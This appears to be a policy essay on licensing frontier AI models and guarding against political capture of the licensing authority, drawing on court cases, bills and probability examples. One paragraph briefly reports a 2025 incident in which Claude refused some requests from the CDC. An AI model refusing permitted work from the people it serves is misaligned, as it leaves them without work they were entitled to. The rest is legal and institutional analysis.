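When a decision has both a legitimate and an improper motive, the European Court of Human Rights asks which was the main one. Georgia arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, in May 2013, after his party had lost power. Prosecutors had reasonable grounds to suspect him of crimes. Months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night and pressed him for information about another politician's death and a former president's bank accounts. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the court found that the main purpose of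 his detention had changed from investigating crimes to getting this information.

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting a right for any purpose that the convention doesn't allow. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), if a government had several purposes, the court looks for the predominant one, meaning the one that "truly actuated the authorities". The court no longer starts by presuming that a government acted in good faith.

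Suppose officials suspend a model because of a real jailbreak and the developer repairs it within a week. If they then keep the model off the market until the developer drops a lawsuit, the predominant purpose has changed, as it did in Merabishvili's case. But if the safety purpose remains stronger, the test doesn't help the company, even if the government also wants to hurt it. By 2018 the court had found this kind of misuse of detention in only seven cases, according to *Enforcement of the ECtHR Grand Chamber Judgment Merabishvili v. Georgia* (Kakhidze, 2018).

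American judges handle mixed motives differently when a company says the government retaliated against its speech. The company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. So a president who loathes a developer can still restrict its model, as long as the government would have treated a friendlier company with the same problem the same way.

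Anthropic won under this approach in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Officials' reactions at the time are often better evidence than their lawyers' later arguments, and Judge Lin noted that nothing showed the CDC was unhappy with the result. The judge also noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

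### Would the Constitution allow licensing at all?

AI companies could also use these rights to challenge a licensing law itself. Mark and Scher (2025), who want the government to restrict dangerous models, examine the likely arguments in *Governing AI R&D* and conclude that licensing could survive in court if Congress drafts the law carefully.

The first argument is that AI is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people read and discuss, but not model weights, which only give instructions to a machine. The First Amendment probably also protects a model's answers as the speech of the person using the model. If so, requiring a licence could be a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which judges have traditionally distrusted. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret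 history of the Vietnam War, because the government couldn't justify stopping them in advance.

Judges are more willing to accept a licensing system if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. Judges developed these safeguards in cases about matters such as film censorship and permits for marches. The safeguards would also protect a developer from a captured authority, which couldn't lawfully leave an application unanswered or refuse it on vague grounds.

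However, a court might decide that the four safeguards aren't necessary because the law regulates what a model can do, not what it says. The line between the two is blurry, since testing whether a model gives bioweapon instructions involves reading its answers. If the government won this argument, it would keep its licensing law, but companies would lose a constitutional protection against abuse of that law. Congress should therefore write the safeguards into the law. However the court ruled, companies could still challenge a demand that a model praise the president, because it would plainly concern speech.

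The second argument comes from administrative law. An agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher think no existing law clearly lets an agency license frontier models. Even with a new statute, a judge can overturn a decision that contradicts the evidence or relies on factors Congress didn't intend the agency to consider, such as a chief executive's donations to the opposition.

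Agencies must also usually follow a slow procedure before changing their rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Mark and Scher consider this too slow for AI and suggest exemptions. Removing the White House reviews would reduce the president's influence, but removing the public comment period would be riskier, because a captured authority could then rewrite a safety test just before a critic applied for a license.

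The third argument is about due process. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. A company that already holds a licence has a strong claim to a hearing before losing it, although in a real emergency the hearing can come afterwards. An applicant's claim is weaker unless the law entitles it to a licence once it meets the conditions. A statute under which the authority "shall" license a model that passes the tests would therefore protect applicants much better than one under which it "may".

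### When the government cites national security

Judges often defer to the government on national security because officials have intelligence that judges lack, and because a judge who wrongly allowed the release of a dangerous model could contribute to a disaster. In Anthropic's appeal, the government argued that deference was "at its apex" for predictions about security, Law & Crime reported. The judges who later ruled for the government treated it as the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to Clearinghouse.

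Roberts's rulings show how much this can matter. A year before the census case, he wrote the opinion upholding President Trump's ban on visitors from several mostly Muslim countries. During his campaign, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country, but the majority accepted that security concerns could justify the policy. A captured AI authority would have a strong reason to describe its decisions as security policy.

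But a judge can notice that officials are using the supposedly dangerous model themselves, or have approved a rival's model with the same weakness, without knowing whether a prediction about the model's dangers is right. Lin relied largely on this kind of evidence, which would help less against a government careful enough to avoid such contradictions.

Classified evidence makes it harder for courts to stop a politically motivated decision because the company may not see the evidence it has to answer. In cases brought by prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, lawyers with security clearances could read secret evidence but couldn't share it with their clients. Using the same arrangement for an AI developer would be much better than having a judge hear only the government's side. The developer's lawyers would also need help from engineers with clearances, since few lawyers can tell whether a test was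 badly designed.

The executive could undermine this remedy because it grants the clearances. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign. A judge ruled the order unconstitutional two months later, but a developer could lose a model's best months in that time. Congress could require the courts to keep a list of cleared lawyers and experts, and could bar officials from removing anyone from it during a case without a judge's consent. A president would probably challenge that as interference with executive control over state secrets.

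Federal judges don't need clearances, but Congress could send these cases to a few judges who have technical advisers and experience with classified files. They would work faster than judges new to the subject, but they might become too trusting if they mostly heard from the government, as the secret court that approved the bulk collection of phone records did.

### Why a correct ruling may come too late

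Most rulings on political motives come long after the government has acted.

| Dispute | Government acted | Court ruled | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon designation, D.C. Circuit | March 2026 | September 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| US census question | March 2018 | June 2019 | 15 months |
| Merabishvili's detention | May 2013 | November 2017 | 4½ years |
| Vullo and the NRA | February 2018 | May 2024 | Over 6 years |
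| Moldova's closure of the television channel NIT | April 2012 | April 2022 | 10 years |

RCTV's eight-year wait was not unusual. After six years, the NRA had won only a ruling that its lawsuit could continue. NIT also waited a long time, and the European Court then ruled for Moldova. Merabishvili won, but he was still in custody in 2018.

The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear Anthropic's case quickly but still took 200 days from the day the company sued. A developer losing $400 million a week would lose over $11 billion in that time. A temporary order early in a case can therefore matter more than the final judgment.

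The D.C. Circuit refused to give Anthropic such an order in April, although it accepted that the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict. Judges who reason this way will seldom suspend an AI safety order, because lost sales will nearly always look small beside a possible catastrophe.

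In the census case, delay hurt the government. The ruling left officials free to try again with a better reason, but they had told the justices that they needed to finalise the form by the end of the month, according to SCOTUSblog. They soon gave up. Under a licensing system, delay hurts the company instead. A law requiring the government to sue before blocking a model would shift the time pressure back to the government, though a dangerous model might stay on sale during the case.

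### Why statistics help little

A company could try to prove bias by comparing its treatment with that of its competitors. Suppose the authority delays all four applications from a critic of the president and four of the 16 from other companies. The critic's delay rate is 100%, compared with 25% for the others.

If the eight delayed applications had been picked at random from the 20, the probability that they would include all four of the critic's is about 1.4%, so chance is a poor explanation. The critic's first application would have an 8 in 20 chance of being delayed. If it was, seven of the remaining 19 applications would be delayed, then six of 18, then five of 17. Multiplying these four fractions gives about 1.4%.

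With fewer applications, the same rates prove much less.

| Critic's applications delayed | Others' applications delayed | Probability that chance alone would give the critic this result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 1.4% |
| 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 13% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 | 40% |

In the second row, the critic's chance of drawing two "delayed" cards is 4 in 10 times 3 in 9, or about 13%. Few judges would find that convincing evidence of a political motive. A developer that applied twice a year would need two years to build a record like the one in the first row, and the models in its earliest applications would be obsolete by then.

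Even the 1.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. It isn't the probability that the government is innocent, and it assumes that every application was equally likely to be delayed. But the critic might build the most capable models, or one faulty safeguard might have held up all four of its applications. And if the 20 applications came from five companies with four each, the chance that at least one company would have all its applications delayed is about 7%. The company bringing the case therefore has to show that it was a known critic before the delays began.

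A court also can't rule out government bias from these figures. A biased authority that had handled only ten applications could easily produce the figures in the second row, and companies that gave in early would appear in the data as prompt approvals. A judge would usually learn more from a close comparison of two similar models than from the delay rates.

### Companies that would rather not sue

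Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's, which Vullo regulated, settled with her department instead of taking her to court. They paid fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million respectively, and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful. They needed to stay in business in New York, whereas the NRA didn't depend on Vullo for a licence and had more reason to fight.

An AI developer would be in the insurers' position, with another application due within months. Anthropic did sue the government in March 2026, and in June the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Nobody has shown that the two events were connected, but a developer deciding whether to sue can't rule it out.

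Allowing parties other than licence holders to sue would help with this. A hospital or newspaper that had lost access to a model could challenge the restriction without putting a licence at risk. Customers might also have a constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects receiving speech as well as producing it.

Challengers would still need standing, which means showing that the government caused them a specific harm that a court could put right. This is easy when an official order blocks a model, but much harder when a company has quietly changed its model's answers. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that social media users who accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to delete posts lacked standing, because they hadn't shown that the government was responsible for the deletions. Congress could make the government's responsibility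 easier to prove by requiring officials to record every request to a developer. An official who wanted an illegal favour might not record the request, but the omission would itself be evidence if an employee later exposed it.

Rivals could also sue if the authority reviewed a favoured company's applications faster. But they might use the same right to delay a competitor's legitimate approval, so Congress would have to let them demand equal treatment for themselves without letting them block another company's licence.

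### Faster and stronger remedies

An automatic stay would suspend a restriction as soon as the company sued. It is the strongest protection against an abusive official, but it is probably too strong, because the developer of a truly dangerous model could put it back on sale by filing a lawsuit. A stay also wouldn't help a company whose model was still waiting for approval, because suspending a refusal doesn't create a licence. To help that company, the law would have to treat the model as provisionally approved.

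A better version would let the restriction start immediately but end after, say, 14 days unless a judge had examined the evidence and extended it. American police can arrest someone without a warrant, but a judge must generally confirm within 48 hours that they had good grounds. A judge who was unsure about a model could allow sales only to vetted customers until the full hearing.

Fast-track review would also weaken threats before anyone sued. In the earlier example, a company threatened with a six-week hold was willing to do any favour that cost it less than $720 million. If the company were sure that a judge would end an unjustified hold after 17 days, the time Anthropic waited for its first order, that limit would fall to about $290 million. That is still a lot of money, and the company could rarely be so sure of winning.

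Damages could reduce the remaining pressure, but they are hard to get from the US government. The main law companies use to challenge federal decisions doesn't let them claim money for lost sales, and a president is immune from damages for official acts. State officials are easier to sue, but even in Vullo's case the justices left open whether she was immune.

Congress could agree to compensate companies when a court finds that the safety reason for a hold was a pretext. Taxpayers would pay, so this would do little to deter a president. It would mostly help companies refuse political demands, since a developer that expected to recover half its losses from a hold would have only half as much to lose. Limiting the payments to proven pretexts would protect officials who made honest mistakes, but companies would then have to prove pretext, which is the hardest thing to prove.

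## Does dividing the licensing power among several bodies protect it?

If one authority decides every licence, an aspiring autocrat has only one body to capture. Lawmakers could divide the work among private verifiers, state governments or other countries, hoping that some would resist. They could also rely on lawsuits, insurance and published information instead of licensing, so that developers would not need anyone's permission.

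### How many bodies have to agree

Suppose three bodies review every model, and an aspiring autocrat has a 20% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. If any of the three can block a release, the autocrat needs to capture only one to stop a critic's model. The chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so this arrangement is much easier to abuse than a single authority. If all three must agree to a block, the autocrat must capture all of them, and the chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

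The figures are reversed when the autocrat wants to keep an ally's dangerous model on sale. If all three bodies must agree to block a model, the autocrat needs to capture only one, but if any body can block alone, the autocrat has to control all three.

| Rule | Autocrat can block a critic's safe model | Autocrat can protect an ally's dangerous model | Three honest bodies stop a dangerous model |
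|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can block | 49% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10% | 10% | 97% |
| All three must agree to block | 0.8% | 49% | 73% |

The first two columns assume that honest bodies make no mistakes. The last assumes that each has a 90% chance of recognising a real danger in time. The figures for a single authority would be 20%, 20% and 90%, so the two-out-of-three rule does better in all three columns.

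But these results depend on the bodies being independent of each other. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, the autocrat will probably capture all of them or none, and the chance of abuse goes back to 20% under every rule. Three new federal agencies would be close to this case, because the Supreme Court has ended removal protection for most federal commissioners. Dividing the power works much better when the bodies answer to different people.

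### Private verifiers

In April 2023, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those goals.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise several private bodies and a developer could choose to be overseen by one of them. If that body confirmed that the developer met a high standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages. A captured government could take away this legal protection, but it couldn't use the scheme to stop a release.

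Ball also wants to regulate whole companies instead of individual models. Developers already update their models almost every week, and future models may keep learning after release, so "a model" is increasingly hard to define legally. Regulating companies would also give officials fewer chances to pressure them. A company that needed approval for every weekly update would have to ask about 50 times a year, but with an audit every six months it would face only two. A bad audit could do more damage, though, because it would cover everything the company does. Ball still preferred licensing auditors to licensing models in 2026.

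The FRONTIER Act would require private verification of the largest developers. Under the July House version, each would have to hire a licensed IVO and give it access to records, systems and employees. At least every six months, the IVO would report its findings to the developer and the under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad report from the government. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

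A developer could release a model while its IVO was still working on a report. A developer with no IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply. The fine would be at most $7 million a week, far less than the $400 million a week that the developer in the earlier examples loses from a blocked release.

### Who licenses the verifiers

The weak point is that every IVO would need a licence from the same under secretary. A president who controlled that official could influence all the IVOs without capturing them one by one.

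The bill lets the under secretary revoke an IVO's licence on several broad grounds. One is that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. Another is that a model the IVO verified didn't reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard, so if an IVO cleared a critic's model, the under secretary could declare the model unsafe and revoke the IVO's licence.

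The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This sensibly protects a strict verifier, but it also makes finding fault safer than approving a model. An IVO that knew which companies the president disliked might be especially strict with them without being asked.

The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Someone who was seriously injured would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". IVOs might refuse the work without some such protection, but limiting lawsuits removes a check that the president doesn't control and leaves IVOs even more dependent on the under secretary.

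The bill also gives IVOs no say in whether the government blocks a model. The secretary of commerce makes that decision, and can issue an emergency order without the agreement of an IVO or even the under secretary. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, so a captured IVO could give the secretary a pretext for an order.

Congress could give the verifiers a real check by requiring an IVO to agree before the secretary can renew an order. To prevent the under secretary from removing an IVO that refuses, Congress could also let an IVO keep working until a court confirms that there are good grounds to revoke its licence.

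### Who chooses and pays them

The developers would choose and pay their IVOs, which creates a risk of capture by industry. King expects competition to improve the verifiers' work, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may not want a strict one either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed.

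IVOs could be under even more pressure, because only the few largest developers would have to hire one. An IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one of them left.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to choose auditors. Factories there picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a system in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The economists found in 2013 that these auditors reported more truthfully and that the factories then polluted less.

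A lottery would help against both kinds of capture, because neither the company nor an official would choose the verifier. But if the under secretary had already removed every independent verifier from the list, the lottery could only pick a loyal one.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses industry capture by requiring an annual report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, examine whether new ones could enter the market and assess their independence from the AI industry. It couldn't punish an IVO, but it could warn Congress if developers were all choosing the most lenient one.

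The report doesn't have to cover independence from the president. Congress could easily add that requirement, and ask the GAO to check whether IVOs tended to lose their licences after clearing models from the president's critics.

### State laws and federal override

A president can't dismiss a governor or a state attorney general, so the states offer a more independent check than several federal agencies would. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the California, New York and Illinois AI laws share most of their main requirements. All three require developers to assess their models' risks, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish a safety plan. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California and New York dropped similar requirements before their laws passed.

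None of the three laws contains the shutdown requirement that helped make California's earlier bill, SB 1047, controversial. A state official therefore has little to withhold from a developer. This matters because state officials can abuse their powers too. The National Rifle Association, for example, accused Maria Vullo, a New York state official, of threatening insurers.

State laws are most useful as a check when a president wants to protect an allied company, because a state could still enforce its own law if federal officials ignored the company's broken safety promises. They are less help to a company that criticizes the president. It could use its published tests to dispute a false claim about its model, but no state could cancel a federal order to take the model off the market.

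Supporters of a federal override want to spare companies from conflicting state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, said it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. This aim is reasonable, since contradictory rules could force a developer to make different products for different states. But Congress's proposals differ greatly in how much state law they would override.

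| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Suspends laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would override state AI laws for three years. King writes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. Its sponsors then narrowed the override, but Rep. Trahan's office confirmed that the July version still targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could keep their rules on how people use AI, on protecting children and on what their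 own agencies buy.

The July override would have removed the audits required by Illinois, leaving federal officials in charge of the only compulsory audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that the bill would displace these state laws even though its own system "might not survive review". If the federal system failed review, the country could lose the state rules without getting lasting federal ones.

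The July version leaves the states a smaller role. State attorneys general could request the IVOs' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. But they couldn't sue over a violation while the US attorney general was already suing over it, and a later federal suit would suspend a state's existing one. A US attorney general who wanted to protect an ally could therefore sue first and settle for a small fine. The November revision would be much safer, because states could also enforce stronger laws of their own.

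The Senate draft would concentrate power in the federal government. Stan reported that it would combine an override of state AI laws with a federal power to block models. The blocking power would give a president a new way to act against critics, and the override would remove one of the main checks on favours to allies.

A president can also pressure the states without an override. CSIS notes that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened the federal funding of states with "onerous" laws. A state that depends on the money may decide not to enforce its law, much as a company may give in to protect its licence.

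### The European Union and foreign testers

The EU's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe. It is part of the European Commission, which has one member from each of the 27 member states and may not take instructions from any national government. When Viktor Orbán was dismantling checks on his power in Hungary, he could nominate one commissioner, but he couldn't tell the Commission how to treat an AI company.

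The Commission can demand information from a developer, test its model, impose fines and, in serious cases, take the model off the European market. Its officials have more discretion than those enforcing the American state laws. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to CSIS, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Dwarkesh Patel fears that a leader would exploit vague terms like these. They are less dangerous when no single leader controls the body applying them, but the Commission could still treat a company unfairly, perhaps to gain an advantage in a trade dispute.

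If the US government does nothing about a dangerous model made by an aspiring autocrat's ally, the EU can still restrict that model in Europe. It can't make the US government allow a critic's model, although European sales might help the critic's company survive a US-only ban.

Foreign testers could also help a critic. If an American official called a model too dangerous to sell, Britain's AI Security Institute could test it and publish its own assessment. A judge or a member of Congress would then have evidence from experts whom the president couldn't fire.

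The American government could make it difficult for foreign institutes to check its claims about a model by denying them access to it. CSIS reports that the June 2026 export controls barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's two models. Applied literally, the controls would have cut off most of the foreign experts who might have checked the government's claims. A foreign institute could still use results from before the order, so developers would gain some protection by giving several institutes early access. But the British government might hesitate to contradict an ally whose intelligence it relies on.

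### Doing without permission altogether

If the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause instead of requiring a license, officials have no approval to delay. Ball calls tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured, America's default way of governing frontier AI. Anyone who suffers harm can sue, usually in a state court, and a president would find it very hard to control all the judges and juries who decide the cases.

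Ball nevertheless doubts that liability is a good way to govern AI development. Most cases are settled or dismissed, so courts seldom establish what happened or set a precedent. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Victims receive only about half the money, compared with about 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. He also argues that AI has so many uses that making a developer pay for all its customers' misdeeds would be like making a phone company pay for every fraud committed by phone.

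These are good reasons to limit lawsuits, but Ball's proposal would replace some of the pressure from independent courts with oversight by bodies that the government authorises, which is a risk if the government is captured. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a developer keep its legal protection for anything it did while certified, even if officials later removed its certifier.

Liability also does little about the worst disasters. A company that helped cause a pandemic could never pay for all the damage, and no payment could compensate the people who died. Once the possible damages exceed everything the company owns, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing more.

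Insurers could encourage caution earlier by charging more for risky models or requiring tests before they sold a policy. But they need to estimate the risk first. Ball points out that in the 1980s uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. If a law required developers to have insurance, an insurer's refusal would work like a refused licence. Officials could then pressure insurers, as Vullo allegedly did.

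Of these alternatives, disclosure is probably the safest from capture, as long as officials can't delay a release by refusing to accept a report, as China's regulators have done with chatbot filings. The FRONTIER Act guards against this fairly well. Large developers must file a statement with their name, owners and contact details each year, but the bill doesn't require the under secretary's acceptance.

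Disclosure alone wouldn't stop a company from publishing an accurate report about a dangerous model and then releasing the model anyway. Customers, journalists and legislators could object, but someone could still use the model to make a weapon the next day. Giving officials fewer powers to abuse makes the public rely more on the companies' own caution.

### The costs of division

Several reviews take longer than one if they happen one after another. If three bodies each took 30 days to clear a model, a developer expecting to earn $400 million a week would lose about $5.1 billion during the 90 days. If the bodies reviewed the model at the same time, they would avoid most of this delay, but the developer would still have to answer three sets of questions and give three groups access to its secrets.

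Dividing the power also lets a developer choose the most lenient verifier, and a president choose whichever agency or law is most likely to produce the desired result. The Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic in 2026 because it had relied on two laws and lost in court under only one. Adding a law or agency protects a company only if the government must then satisfy every one, rather than any one it chooses.

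Voters may also have trouble knowing whom to hold responsible. After a disaster, the federal regulator might blame the private verifier, which might blame the developer or a state. A single authority at least makes it clear who was responsible.

The hardest problem is that requiring several bodies to agree slows the response to an emergency. One compromise would let any of three bodies halt a model for 14 days, but require two of them to extend the halt. A captured body could delay the release of a critic's model for two weeks, but would need a second body's vote to extend the delay. It also couldn't prevent the other two from stopping an ally's dangerous model. The law would have to allow only one short halt per model, because three captured bodies could otherwise take turns halting a model and keep it off the market for six weeks without voting to extend.
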